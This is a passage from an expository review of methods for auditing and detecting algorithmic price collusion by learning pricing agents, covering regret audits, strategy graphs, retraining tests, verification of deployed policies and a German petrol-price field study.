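| 1.10 | 1.62 | 0.007 |
| 1.20 | 1.67 | 0.001 |
| 1.26 | 1.70 | 0 |

If the auditor can establish that the seller's cost is between 0.90 and 1.10, the lowest possible regret is 0.007, and a strict enough audit will fail the seller. If the range runs up to 1.30, the seller passes at any threshold. More extreme collusion is harder to attribute to high costs. When both sellers charge the monopoly price of 1.92, regret at the true cost is about 0.07, and only a cost above 1.5 would bring it to zero.

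### Estimating sales at other prices

The figures above take for granted that the auditor knows how much the seller would have sold at 1.57, a price it never charged. In practice the auditor has to estimate this from the seller's records, which Hartline, Long and Zhang call a transcript. For each period the transcript contains three things:

1. the probability with which the agent was going to choose each possible price;
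2. the price it then drew and posted;
3. the quantity it sold.

The transcript does not include rivals' prices, and the agent's code stays private. But the seller must show that it drew its prices at random with the stated probabilities, which Hartline and colleagues say it could do with standard cryptography.

The random draws act as a small experiment within the seller's ordinary trading. Suppose an agent charges 1.70 with a probability of 95 per cent and 1.57 with a probability of 5 per cent. When it draws 1.57, it sells to 0.564 of buyers. The auditor divides this by the probability of the draw and enters 0.564/0.05 = 11.3 as that period's estimated sales at 1.57. For every period when the agent drew 1.70, the auditor enters zero for 1.57. Each entry is far from the true figure, but one period in twenty at 11.3 and the rest at zero average out to 0.564. Statisticians call this a propensity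 score estimator. It remains correct on average even when demand or rivals' prices change from one period to the next, because chance alone decides which periods get the lower price.

The test cannot work for a price that the agent has no chance of choosing. Hartline, Long and Zhang therefore require the agent to give every price some minimum probability in every period. They prove that a seller can adapt any competent agent to do this by having it choose prices at random in a small share of periods. With 15 possible prices and a minimum of 1 per cent each, that share is 15 per cent. The seller loses some profit on the random prices, and this loss counts towards the seller's regret.

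To reach a verdict, the auditor sets a target level of regret, $r$, and then:

1. estimates the seller's calibrated regret at each cost in the allowed range;
2. takes the lowest of these estimates;
3. adds a margin of error, which is larger if the agent experimented little or the transcript is short;
4. passes the seller if the total is no more than $2r$.

With enough data, a seller whose true regret is at most $r$ will very probably pass, and one whose regret is at least $2r$ at every allowed cost will very probably fail. A seller between those levels may pass or fail.

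The number of periods that is enough to guarantee this is

$$T = 2\ln\!\left(\frac{2k^2}{a}\right)\left(\frac{k\,\bar{p}}{r}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{m}+1\right)^2$$

where $k$ is the number of possible prices, $\bar{p}$ is the highest of them, $m$ is the minimum probability of each price and $a$ is the accepted chance of a wrong verdict. Take the 15 prices that Calvano and colleagues used, of which the highest is 1.97, a minimum probability of 1 per cent and a 5 per cent chance of error. To be sure of failing a seller with a regret of 0.017, the auditor needs a target of about 0.008. The formula then gives 2.5 trillion periods, or some 80,000 years at one price a second.

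The guarantee covers the worst case, in which demand can change arbitrarily from period to period, so an audit might need far less data in a market with steadier demand. Hartline, Wang and Zhang nevertheless list the data requirement among the method's limitations and consider the method best suited to online markets with very frequent sales. Making an audit stricter by halving the target regret quadruples the number of periods it needs.

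### Prices the seller never tries

Requiring a seller to try every price would exclude many legitimate businesses. A shop may charge 2.99 but never 3.00, or avoid prices it knows would be absurd. Many sellers also keep no record of the probabilities behind their prices. The 2025 version of the audit deals with both problems. If an agent changes its behaviour slowly, the auditor can approximate the missing probabilities by pooling the agent's prices over time. For prices the seller never tries, the auditor assumes the worst case consistent with the data.

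This produces what Hartline and colleagues call pessimistic calibrated regret, the highest regret compatible with the records. Its one assumption about buyers is that a higher price never increases sales. Sales at an untried price can therefore be no higher than at the next lower price the seller has tried. If the seller has tried no lower price, the auditor must allow that every buyer might have bought.

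This rule is harsh on an agent that has only ever charged 1.70. As far as the records show, it might have sold to everyone at 1.69. With a cost of 1, it would then have made 0.69 instead of 0.304, so its pessimistic regret is at least 0.38, although its true regret is 0.017. The competitive seller with a cost of 1.26 might have made 0.43 at 1.69 instead of 0.19, so its pessimistic regret is at least 0.24, although its true regret is zero. Both fail because neither has produced any evidence about demand at other prices.

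Hartline and colleagues accept this because they think the seller should have to show that it is competitive. They also prove that a more lenient method using the same records could not reliably fail sellers whose regret stays high. A seller can therefore fail either because it missed profitable prices or because it experimented too little for anyone to tell whether it did. An authority would have to find out which before drawing any conclusion about collusion.

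### Q-learning sellers and the cost range

Hartline, Wang and Zhang tried the audit on simulated Q-learning agents that had no memory and started with optimistic profit estimates. They reused the market from their earlier example, with costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and gave the agents 19 possible prices. The agents chose a price at random 1 per cent of the time and played for a million periods, and the researchers repeated the simulation 100 times.

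In most runs the agents settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, earning 0.169 and 0.122. In the most profitable competitive outcome, they would have charged 0.50 and 0.55 and earned 0.159 and 0.114. This was spurious collusion, because the agents had no memory and so could not have punished each other.

Seller 1's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1 and about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, an auditor who knew the cost would have flagged the seller, and one who thought 0.3 was possible would have passed it. The seller had not lied. Its agent used the correct cost and still arrived at prices that would have been reasonable for a firm with a higher one. More data would not have helped, because the regret at the true cost levelled off above zero while the regret at the higher cost, apart from the loss due to random prices, kept shrinking.

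The example shows how the cost range affects the result, but not that the full audit would work on a million periods of data, because it compares the estimated regret directly with the threshold and leaves out the margin of error. With so few random prices, the published formula gives a margin of about 150 for a 5 per cent chance of error. Sellers in this market earn less than 0.2 a period, so none could pass with that margin.

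Hartline, Wang and Zhang propose investigating a seller's costs when they are uncertain. US competition law bans some practices outright, under a per se rule, and requires courts to assess others in context, under the rule of reason. The researchers see the audit as a per se rule, which would make it illegal to use an agent that fails. Working out which costs are reasonable in a particular market would fall under the rule of reason. They add that the law could require outside software vendors to log the cost figures their clients enter.

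How well this works depends on how precisely an authority can establish costs. At the chosen threshold, an assumed cost of about 0.23, a little over twice the true cost, would have been enough for the Q-learning seller to pass. In the standard market, overestimating the cost by 26 per cent removes all the regret from a price of 1.70, and overestimating it by 20 per cent removes most of it. Two estimates of a real firm's unit cost could easily differ by that much. An operator has an easier task and could run the same calculation on its own agent without waiting for an authority.

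The audit also assumes that the seller's cost stays the same throughout. This assumption fits a product the seller can reorder at a steady price, but it fits airline seats poorly, because the cost of selling a seat today includes the lost chance of selling it for more later, and that chance changes as departure approaches.

### Honest sellers with bad software

An audit for low regret tests how well a seller optimises its prices, so an innocent seller can fail it. A firm might buy a poor pricing agent, or train a good one badly, and overcharge without colluding with its rivals. The audit's name would then wrongly suggest that the firm had colluded.

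Hartline, Wang and Zhang acknowledge this but do not consider it a serious problem for a per se rule. They argue that firms use pricing algorithms to make money and that algorithms that optimise well are readily available, so a firm is unlikely to have a good business reason for using one that doesn't. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) adds that a seller that deliberately charges a high price in the hope that rivals will follow looks the same in the data as one that does so out of ignorance. The review therefore defines only competitive behaviour, not collusion, and neither seller meets its definition.

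This is a reasonable defence of the audit as a product standard. A regulator may require firms to use software that does not overcharge, just as it may require accurate scales, without having to prove intent. Failing the audit is a weak basis for accusing a particular firm of collusion, since the memoryless Q-learning agents fail even when the audit uses their true cost, although neither threatens the other. The defence also assumes that good algorithms work as well in a firm's real market as in theory, where costs are fixed and data plentiful. A small seller with a few sales a day might use an excellent algorithm and never gather enough data to pass.

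One way to protect innocent firms is to use "safe tests", which competitive firms will almost certainly pass, given enough data, whatever the economic conditions. Ortner, Chassang and colleagues (2022) study such tests for cartels in auctions and show that screening with them does not harm competitive industries or create new ways to collude. The tests protect firms that optimise, but a badly trained agent may not count as competitive and so may not be protected.

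Another way is to protect sellers that pass and leave the position of those that fail unchanged. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) suggests such a safe harbour for algorithms that pass statistical tests on data from their actual use. The protection should cover only the period audited, because calibrated regret describes what an agent did, not what it might do. Hartline, Wang and Zhang imagine a seller that secretly tosses a coin to choose between a collusive algorithm and a competitive one. The seller passes if the coin picks the competitive one. They prove that no test on the records alone could reliably do better.

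### A monitor attached to the agent

An audit finds high regret only after buyers have paid too much. In *Regulating Collusion* (2023), Chassang and Ortner propose preventing high regret by requiring each seller to attach a monitoring program, or "pricing wrapper", to its agent. The wrapper and the agent together would have to satisfy a no-regret condition, whatever the agent would have done alone. Hartline, Wang and Zhang point out that this also works as a per se rule, since it bans any agent that runs without the wrapper.

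An authority that relied on wrappers would need the power to make firms install them and a way to check that they stay switched on. The wrapper also needs a cost figure and an estimate of demand to calculate what other prices would have earned. An operator that enters the cost itself could overstate it, and the wrapper would then allow prices that suit the false figure.

Demand is a further difficulty. The idea grew out of work by Chassang and colleagues on procurement auctions, where the auction rules and the other firms' bids are enough to calculate exactly what a different bid would have won. Hartline, Wang and Zhang say that applying that approach to ordinary shops with differing products would require additional assumptions about buyers. One advantage of the auction method over the transcript audit is that it allows a firm's cost to change from one round to the next.

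### Comparing prices with simulated ones

Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, propose a test that needs only the two sellers' prices. They base it on the choices of the agents' designers, who each set a learning rate, a discount factor and a fixed rate of random exploration. They gave each designer 1,000 possible combinations of these settings and simulated each of the one million pairings 40 times. The two sellers offered identical products that cost nothing to make.

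Carissimo and colleagues found one pair of settings at which neither designer could earn more by changing only its own agent's settings. At this pair, both agents chose at random 28 per cent of the time, and their prices were erratic and only slightly above the competitive level. The agents did not reach the steady high prices that Calvano and colleagues reported. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that such prices require designers to coordinate their settings, and they regard that coordination as explicit collusion.

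The test compares observed prices with simulated prices from designers who compete, designers who coordinate, and agents whose exploration fades. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 90 per cent of the simulated prices are at or below 2 but only 30 per cent of the observed prices are, the gap at that point is 60 percentage points. Erratic prices that are similar for both sellers and close to the bottom of the range are consistent with competing designers. Steady prices, or erratic prices that differ markedly between the sellers, are inconsistent with competing designers.

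The simulated prices are a fair comparison only if the real sellers use similar Q-learning agents in a similar market. Carissimo and colleagues say their greatest limitation is not knowing which algorithms companies use. The test would also reject two honest sellers with a cost of 1.26 who both charge a steady 1.70, because its reasoning implies that competing designers would keep their agents experimenting. Few real firms are likely to set more than a quarter of their prices at random, so a steady price is weak evidence of coordination.

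### An authority that learns whom to audit

The tests described so far all use a criterion that a person set in advance. In *Detecting Algorithmic Collusion by Algorithms*, An, Xu and Zhu (2025) let a simulated authority learn its own criterion by Q-learning. Two firms, also run by Q-learning, decide how much of an identical product to make, and the price rises when they produce less. The authority observes both quantities and decides whether to audit. Each audit costs the authority 0.05. If the audit uncovers collusion, the authority earns a reward and the firms lose 0.05.

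When both firms had a constant cost of 1 and no authority was monitoring them, each produced 0.274 units, 18 per cent below the competitive quantity of 0.333. With the authority present, they produced at least the competitive quantity, and the price fell from 1.45 to about 1.33. The authority had learned to audit firms that produced too little, and it rarely needed to audit them once they had stopped underproducing.

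Auditing worked less well when each firm's cost varied at random between 0.75 and 1.25, because low output could come from either a high-cost firm competing honestly or a low-cost firm colluding. Auditing raised output to the competitive average only when the reward was at least twice the cost of an audit. The authority also learned to audit low quantities more often, and high-cost firms responded by producing well above their own competitive quantity, so part of the increase in output came from firms that had good reason to produce less.

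An and colleagues assume that every audit reveals the firms' true costs, from which the authority calculates exactly what they should have produced. The authority therefore learns from correct verdicts, which real authorities rarely have. It also learns over a very large number of periods. A mistaken audit costs it only the 0.05 it spends on any audit, and complying with one costs the firm nothing.

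An authority could train a classifier on simulated price histories labelled as collusive or competitive, instead of on real firms. The labels would be correct because the simulation's builder knows the costs. But two sellers with a cost of 1 and two with a cost of 1.26 can both charge a constant price of 1.70, so the same price history would appear under both labels. For that history, the classifier could at best report how often each label occurred in its training data, which depends on the simulations that someone chose to run.

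## Tests that query or retrain the pricing policy

An auditor cannot tell from a price record whether two sellers charging 1.70 are colluding, but can learn more by querying their pricing agents. The auditor could test what each agent would charge if its rival had cut its price to 1.57 in the previous period. An agent that would drop to 1.50 might be deterring price cuts, while one that would still charge 1.70 is not. If the policy is frozen, the auditor can find its response to any possible cut without forcing one in the market.

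### From two policies to a graph

Eschenbaum and Meylahn suppose an auditor can query a frozen policy from each of two sellers. As in the standard market, a state is the pair of prices the sellers charged last period. The auditor queries each policy for its next price in every possible state. These two prices form the next state, so the auditor can draw an arrow from each state to the one that follows it. Eschenbaum and Meylahn call the result a strategy graph.

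Each state has exactly one arrow leaving it, and there are finitely many states, so every route through the graph ends in a loop, called an attractor. The loop may contain several states or a single state whose arrow points back to itself, in which case prices stay constant.

The smallest example uses the standard market with only three prices: 1.47 (competitive), 1.70 (halfway) and 1.92 (monopoly). Two sellers with three prices each give nine states. The table compares a competitive pair of policies with a collusive pair.

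| Prices last period | Next prices, competitive pair | Next prices, collusive pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both 1.92 | Both 1.47 | Both 1.92 |
| Both 1.47 | Both 1.47 | Both 1.92 |
| Any of the other seven pairs | Both 1.47 | Both 1.47 |

The collusive pair of sellers both charge 1.92 until one of them charges a different price. Both then charge 1.47 for one period and return to 1.92. Each seller earns 0.337 per period at 1.92. A seller that cut its price to 1.70 would earn 0.41 in that period and 0.223 in the next, so the cut would lower its discounted profit if its discount factor is above about 0.64.

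Eschenbaum and Meylahn use two main measures to describe the difference between such graphs:

- Maximum betweenness looks for a bottleneck. For each state outside the attractor, the auditor counts how many states have a route to the attractor that passes through it, including the state itself. The measure is the highest of these counts.
- Attractor in-degree is the number of arrows that arrive at the attractor, including its own. If the attractor is a cycle, the auditor takes the average over the states in it.

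In the competitive graph, every state leads straight to the attractor, so each of the eight other states lies only on its own route. Maximum betweenness is 1, and all nine arrows arrive at the attractor, including its own. In the collusive graph, the routes from the seven states in the last row pass through the state where both sellers charge 1.47. That state also lies on its own route, so maximum betweenness is 8. Only two arrows arrive at the attractor, one from the 1.47 state and one from the attractor itself.

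Neither measure uses costs, demand or even the prices attached to the states, so an auditor who can't tell whether a seller's cost is 1 or 1.26 can still calculate both measures.

### Evidence from known and learned policies

With three prices it is possible to list every pair of policies from which neither seller would gain by switching, as the discount factor varies. There are 101 of these equilibria. Eschenbaum and Meylahn sorted them by the price on the attractor of the largest connected part of the graph:

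| | Competitive (28) | Partly collusive (48) | Fully collusive (25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price both sellers charge | 1.47 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Maximum betweenness, average and range | 1 (always 1) | 5.3 (3 to 8) | 7.5 (5 to 8) |
| Attractor in-degree, average and range | 6.8 (5 to 9) | 4.3 (2 to 7) | 2.5 (2 to 5) |

Across the 101 equilibria, the collusion index has a correlation of +0.94 with betweenness and −0.83 with in-degree. Eschenbaum and Meylahn used these same equilibria to choose the measures, so the correlations don't test them. They later tested the measures on policies that agents had learned.

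The study trained pairs of Q-learning agents 1,800 times with 15 prices, which gives 225 states. At the usual discount factor of 0.95, every run ended above the competitive profit, leaving no competitive graphs for comparison, so the study also trained less patient agents, with discount factors down to 0.1. Across all runs, the correlations with the collusion index were +0.67 for betweenness and −0.67 for in-degree. Among patient agents alone, they were +0.73 and −0.56. In the most collusive of those runs, with an index above 0.8, the median betweenness was 223 out of a possible 224, so nearly every disturbance led back to the high price through the same state.

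A correlation of 0.67 leaves more than half of the variation in the index unexplained. The measures follow the average closely as the discount factor rises, but individual runs scatter widely around that average. An authority investigates individual markets, so the scatter matters more to it than the average.

The signs were the same for a different learning algorithm, Decentralized Q-learning, in 600 runs with five prices. Betweenness was about as strong as before (+0.66), while in-degree was weaker (−0.41).

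### Pairing agents that never met

Eschenbaum and Meylahn also wanted competitive outcomes from agents with a discount factor of 0.95, so they rematched the agents, pairing one from one training run with an opponent from another. They switched learning off and let the two play, and the average collusion index fell from 0.65 to 0.14.

The technique comes from *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2021), which argued that firms would train their agents privately before using them, so the agents would meet unfamiliar rivals in the market. The agents in the study reached indices of 0.70 to 0.87 with their training partners but priced competitively, on average, against unfamiliar agents trained in the same way. Each agent had fitted its responses to its training partner. When allowed to keep learning, the agents recovered much of the lost collusion, but only after a very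 large number of periods.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the exercise with 2,000 pairings and a price-based index, which fell from 0.67 to 0.13. It fell just as far when the two agents came from different pairs that had settled on the same price. Both agents had learned to charge that price, but they had learned different ways of returning to it.

The results make it risky to judge an agent on its own. A regulator might set up a sandbox in which each firm's agent plays against standard opponents. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested their agents against nine scripted rivals, and the index averaged 0.16. One rival was scripted to keep its price high for as long as the agent did, and to retaliate permanently otherwise. In a separate trial that began at the high price, 77 per cent of agents undercut this rival within four periods. The agents would look nearly competitive in such a sandbox,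 although they charge much more with their usual partners. An auditor therefore needs to test together the policies that face each other in the market.

Rematching also reveals a weakness in the betweenness measure. When Eschenbaum and Meylahn combined the rematched pairs with the original ones, betweenness had a correlation of +0.69 with the index, but within the rematched pairs alone the correlation was only +0.06. These pairs priced competitively, but their average betweenness was still 89 out of 224 because each agent kept its half of an old bottleneck. In-degree had a stronger correlation within this group, at −0.46. An auditor who relied on betweenness would suspect some sellers that were charging competitive prices.

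### Limits of the graph

Eschenbaum and Meylahn present their measures as a screen and give no cutoff that holds across markets. A bottleneck may come from an operational constraint, or from arbitrary responses in states that the agents rarely visited in training. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso show how much structure can arise without learning. They filled 1,024 pairs of tables with random numbers. After a forced price change, 70 per cent of the trials returned to the original price, compared with 99 per cent for trained agents. The random pairs took an average of 14 periods to return, while the trained pairs took five. A similar baseline for betweenness would help an authority decide which values are high enough to be suspicious.

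The measures cannot detect permanent retaliation. If any departure from 1.92 in the nine-state example led to 1.47 forever, the graph would split into two parts. One would contain only the state where both agents charge 1.92, and the other would contain the remaining eight states, which all lead to the competitive price. The measures describe the larger part, so the pair looks competitive even if it is charging 1.92. Of the 28 equilibria in the competitive column above, 27 contain a hidden collusive branch of this kind. Calculating the measures at the highest-priced attractor doesn't help, because no route leads back to it from the punishment, and the correlation for betweenness drops to +0.02.

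Eschenbaum and Meylahn found that Q-learning agents rarely learn such policies. Other methods may produce them more often. Frick took a snapshot of a trained neural network and traced where prices would go from different starting points. That run had two resting points, one near the competitive price and one above the monopoly price. Prices drifted back to the high point after a small cut but went to the low point after a larger one.

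Frick's exercise also shows that an auditor can map a policy with continuous prices by sampling it. The graph measures themselves require a finite list of prices and a single definite response in each state, and so far Eschenbaum and Meylahn have tested them only with two sellers. The number of states is

$$m^{nl}$$

where $m$ is the number of prices, $n$ the number of sellers and $l$ the number of past periods the agents remember. With 15 prices, two sellers and one period the result is 225. Three sellers and two periods give 11,390,625. At 1,000 queries a second, an auditor could still get through those in about three hours, but with 100 prices instead of 15 the same audit would take more than 30 years. Sampling would shorten it at the risk of missing the few states that form the bottleneck. Commercial agents probably use a more compact description of the market, since they would have trouble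 learning in so many states too, and the auditor would then have to find out what that description contains.

Because the graph has no price labels, it also can't show whether prices in the attractor are high. Zhou's *Beyond price traces* (2026), as Eschenbaum and Meylahn describe it, classifies attractors by their price and by the number of states that lead to them. An anonymous technical disclosure, *Policy-Graph Audit Method for Algorithmic Collusion Detection in Multi-Agent Pricing Systems* (2026), sets out a similar score. It places each attractor's average price on a scale between the competitive and monopoly prices and weights the result by the share of states that lead there. The auditor then needs the competitive and monopoly benchmarks again, which require estimates of cost and demand. The weighting would also understate permanent retaliation, since the collusive attractor in the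 nine-state example would count for only one-ninth of the score.

Zhou also studies ways of removing high-priced attractors. Another anonymous disclosure, *Attractor Surgery for Post-Training Repair of Collusive Pricing Policies* (2026), proposes a way to do this for a Q-learning table. The editor finds the states on a high-priced attractor and changes the table so that the agent's preferred price in those states is the one that would earn the most in a single period, leaving the rest of the table unchanged. Since this change may send prices to a different high-priced attractor, the editor redraws the whole graph and repeats the process until none is left.

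### Retraining one agent

Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, proposes a test that doesn't require anyone to interpret a policy. Once two agents have settled, the test holds one agent's policy fixed while the other starts exploring again from scratch and learns the best way to play against it. If the retrained agent earns more than before, its old policy wasn't the most profitable one against that rival, which Courthoud takes as a sign of collusion.

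The reasoning is that agents who reach high prices by learning at the same time end up with imperfect policies, and an agent exploring against a fixed opponent can find the imperfections. In Courthoud's simulations, retraining raised an agent's profits when the agents had been colluding, but not when the rival always charged the competitive price.

That comparison favours the test, because Courthoud fixed the competitive rival's price by hand. Real competitors may have learned imperfect policies that a retrained agent could also exploit. The test would also flag spurious collusion, since an agent that had never discovered a profitable price cut would find it during retraining.

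Well-constructed collusion, however, would pass this test. Against the collusive policy in the nine-state example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 can do no better than charge 1.92 forever, so retraining would not raise its profit. The test therefore detects collusion only where the retaliation is badly designed. The same seller would fail an audit for calibrated regret, which does not account for retaliation.

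Q-learning agents seem to be poor enough at retaliating for the test to work on them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated, in effect, what each of 2,048 agents would gain from perfect retraining. The average gain was 17.5 per cent, and only 124 agents had nothing to gain. When they repeated the calculation on five pairs trained until their policies stabilised, as in the 2020 experiment, the average gain was still 10.4 per cent. They interpret the much smaller losses reported by Calvano and colleagues as counting only single price changes, whereas a retrained agent can learn a whole sequence.

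Running the test in a live market would be expensive. Courthoud's agents took between 500,000 and 1.5 million periods to settle and charged random prices in many of them. Every rival would also have to stop learning in the meantime. Courthoud considers this infeasible. A simulator would avoid the expense, but its builder would have to estimate demand to calculate the retrained agent's profits.

### Using one seller's own exploration

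Courthoud's alternative relies on the random prices that an agent has already tried. The procedure needs the records of only one seller:

1. For every combination of state and price in the log, take the most recent profit and the state that followed.
2. Treat these as a description of how the market works, including how the rival reacts.
3. Calculate the most profitable policy for a market that works that way.
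4. Compare it with the policy the agent actually uses, and see whether it performs better.

With colluding agents, the calculated policy consistently charged more competitive prices than the original. With a rival fixed at the competitive price, the calculation found no more profitable strategy. When the agents observed each other's prices, however, the new policy did not earn significantly more than the original, which Courthoud attributes to fitting the policy too closely to a few observations. In an online summary of *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, Courthoud calls the test "extremely successful" in a controlled setting. That is a fair description of the shift in prices, but the profit results are weaker evidence for an investigator who needs to show that the seller passed up profit.

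Part of the problem is that most of the log's data on unusual states is old. Once both agents have settled, they rarely try anything new, so this data comes from when the rival was still learning and may have responded differently. Using more observations for each entry would reduce the noise but bring in even older data.

### Agents that cannot see their rivals

A regulator might try to avoid this testing by restricting what pricing agents can observe. The economist Joseph Harrington suggested in 2018 that, in a setting as simple as the standard market, the law could prohibit agents that base their prices on a rival's past prices. He did not recommend the rule for real markets, but it is appealing because an auditor can check a list of inputs much more easily than a learned policy. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) considers a similar rule, on the grounds that an agent that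 can't react to its rivals can't threaten them.

Courthoud tested the rule by giving each agent only its own previous price. The agents chose among five prices in a market where buyers were more price-sensitive than usual. Over 100 simulations, their prices ended up closer to the monopoly level than to the competitive one.

When Courthoud forced one of these agents to cut its price, the rival did nothing, because it couldn't observe the cut. The agent that had made the cut then in effect punished itself by lowering its price even further for a few periods before returning to the original level. It earned more in the period of the cut and less afterwards.

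This behaviour survives because the agent rarely experiments twice in a row. After a random price cut, it will almost certainly return to its learned policy in the next period and cut the price further. The poor profit that follows lowers its estimate of the first cut's value. To discover that it should have stayed at the first lower price, it would have to choose that price at random in two consecutive periods. An agent that experiments once in 100 periods experiments twice in a row only about once in 10,000.

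Whether this is collusion depends on the definition. There is a reward-punishment scheme of sorts, but neither seller deters the other. An agent that cut its price and kept it low would earn more for as long as its rival, which can't see the cut, kept its own price high. An agent that doesn't do this has missed an easy profit, so "spurious collusion" seems the better label. Checking the agents' inputs would have cleared both sellers.

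Restricting the agents' inputs may even make high prices more durable. Eschenbaum and colleagues also trained agents that saw only their own last price. These agents reached high profits in some versions of the market, mainly those with higher costs, and earned almost as much when paired with rivals they had not trained against. With less information, they had learned simpler policies that did not depend on a particular rival.

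Hiding rivals' prices from pricing agents does not reliably raise prices, however. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, studied sellers that estimate a demand curve from their own prices and sales, and randomly vary their prices to keep learning. If the variation stayed large, prices converged to the competitive level. If it faded at a standard rate, three simulations with identical settings ended near the competitive price, near the collusive price and somewhere in between. Sellers that also tracked their rivals' prices earned more than those that did not. A firm would therefore be unwise to hide rivals' prices from its agent in the hope of collusive profits, and a regulator can't predict from the agents' inputs which outcome a market will reach.

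### Who could run the tests

| Test | What it requires | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy graph | Frozen policies of all the sellers, and a list of what each policy responds to | An authority with compulsory powers, or a vendor that supplies every seller |
| Rematching | Several separately trained copies of each agent | Researchers, or a vendor before it releases its software |
| Retraining | One agent's learning software, a frozen copy of its rival and a simulated market | An authority with compulsory powers, or a vendor that supplies both sellers |
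| One seller's exploration data | A log of that seller's prices and profits, with rivals' posted prices if its agent observes them | The operator, or an authority that obtains the log |

An operator has a commercial reason to run the last test and to act on a positive result, usually by lowering its prices. It would have little reason to disclose a result suggesting that its high price was safe.

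### Checking that the queried policy is the deployed one

All the tests on frozen policies assume that the auditor has received the policy that sets prices in the market, which Eschenbaum and Meylahn say an authority would need to verify. Research on audits of other algorithms raises the same concern. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) distinguishes the model that a platform shows its users from the one it shows an auditor. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) finds that a platform that controls the answers may need to change only a few to hide unfair treatment.

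In the nine-state example, one false answer from one seller is enough to reduce the maximum betweenness the auditor measures from 8 to 1. Suppose both sellers charge 1.92 and the auditor asks seller 1 what it would charge after a period in which both had charged 1.47. The true answer is 1.92, but the seller says 1.47. Prices then no longer appear to return to the collusive level after a punishment, so the high-price state becomes a separate part of the graph, and the auditor examines the larger part.

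An auditor can feed the frozen policy the prices from past periods and check whether it reproduces the prices the seller posted. This would expose a firm that handed over a completely different policy, but it would miss the false answer above because the market never visits the state in question. The check covers only states the market has visited, and the auditor asked for the policy to learn what it would do in the others.

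Cryptography could more firmly link the policy an auditor tests to the one that sets prices. A firm can publish a commitment, a short code computed from its policy that would no longer match if the policy changed. It can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that an answer came from the committed policy without revealing the policy. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) describes a system in which an outsider chooses an audit calculation and the firm proves that it ran the calculation on the committed model. For a pricing agent, the firm would have to supply such proofs for its posted prices as well as its answers to the auditor, because otherwise it could commit to one policy and set prices with another.

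Even then, the auditor has to trust parts of the surrounding system. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes a bank that must prove its credit scores come from an approved model, where the auditor still needs separate evidence about the integrity of the deployed system before issuing a certificate. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examines how the assumptions behind cryptographic certificates differ from the conditions in which firms use them.

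Learning agents are also harder to test because their policies change for legitimate reasons. *CertClaim* (2026), a paper on checking which model a coding service runs, finds that existing methods either wrongly flag honest providers after authorised updates or miss modified versions of the model. It proposes that the provider declare its authorised versions, so that the auditor can test whether one of them explains all the evidence. A pricing agent that updates itself after every sale has too many versions to declare in advance. An authority could collect a frozen copy every week, but the agent could change its responses between copies.

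## Field studies of markets with pricing software

Researchers who study real markets can seldom query a pricing agent's policy. They usually have little data beyond posted prices, and they often don't know which sellers use pricing software. They therefore compare many markets, with and without the software, and look for a difference in prices that other factors don't explain.

### Germany's petrol price database

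Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, made this comparison for petrol stations in Germany, where AI-based pricing software became widely available in 2017. The study was possible because German stations have had to report every price change in real time since August 2013 to the Market Transparency Unit for Fuels, part of the national competition authority. The unit passes the prices to apps, websites and car navigation systems so that motorists can find the cheapest station nearby. The researchers used price data from one of these services, covering every station in the country from January 2016 to December 2018.

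The record was complete enough for the researchers to count how often each station changed its price, measure how quickly it reacted to its neighbours, and identify stations with no neighbours. They could also compare each station's behaviour before and after the software arrived, which would have been impossible if they had started collecting prices only after hearing about the software.

Costs are also easier to estimate for petrol than for most products, because a station's main expense is fuel, which has a quoted wholesale price. Assad and colleagues used the gap between retail and wholesale prices as the station's margin. The database does not record how much each station sold, so they could not calculate profits, the collusion index or calibrated regret.

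Germany set up the database because it was worried about tacit collusion, but the data may have helped the pricing software. Clark and Ershov (2023), summarising the study in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, point out that compulsory disclosure gives pricing agents training data and a perfect view of their rivals' prices.

### Inferring which stations had the software

Stations do not announce that they have bought pricing software. Assad and colleagues inferred it from sudden lasting changes in how a station set its prices, which statisticians call structural breaks. They looked for breaks in four markers:

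- the number of price changes per day;
- the speed of the station's response to a competitor's price change;
- its responsiveness to changes in the price of crude oil;
- its responsiveness to local weather.

They chose these because vendors advertise software that reacts quickly and continuously to market conditions.

To find a break, the researchers tried every week as a possible break date and measured how much better the data fit when they allowed a change in that week. In its simplest form, the measure is

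$$F = \frac{S_0 - S_1}{S_1/(n-2)}$$

where $n$ is the number of weeks, $S_0$ is the sum of squared deviations from a single average for the whole period, and $S_1$ is the same sum when the weeks before and after the break each have their own average. The week with the highest $F$ is the best candidate. This is the Quandt likelihood ratio test.

Suppose a station changed its price 4, 6, 5, 9, 11 and 10 times a day in six successive weeks. The overall average is 7.5, and $S_0$ is 41.5.

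| Break placed after | Averages before and after | $S_1$ | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 2 | 5 and 8.75 | 22.75 | 3.3 |
| Week 3 | 5 and 10 | 4 | 37.5 |
| Week 4 | 6 and 10.5 | 14.5 | 7.4 |

The best candidate is the break after week 3. A single break could have many causes, such as a new manager or a new competitor across the road. Assad and colleagues therefore counted a station as an adopter only if its best-candidate breaks in at least two of the four markers fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations met that condition.

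Coincidence alone is weaker evidence than it may appear. Every series has a week with the highest $F$, even if nothing happened to the station. If a station's four best-candidate weeks were scattered at random over three years, the chance that some two of them would fall within four weeks of each other is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{3 \times 4}{156}\right)^4 \approx 0.27$$

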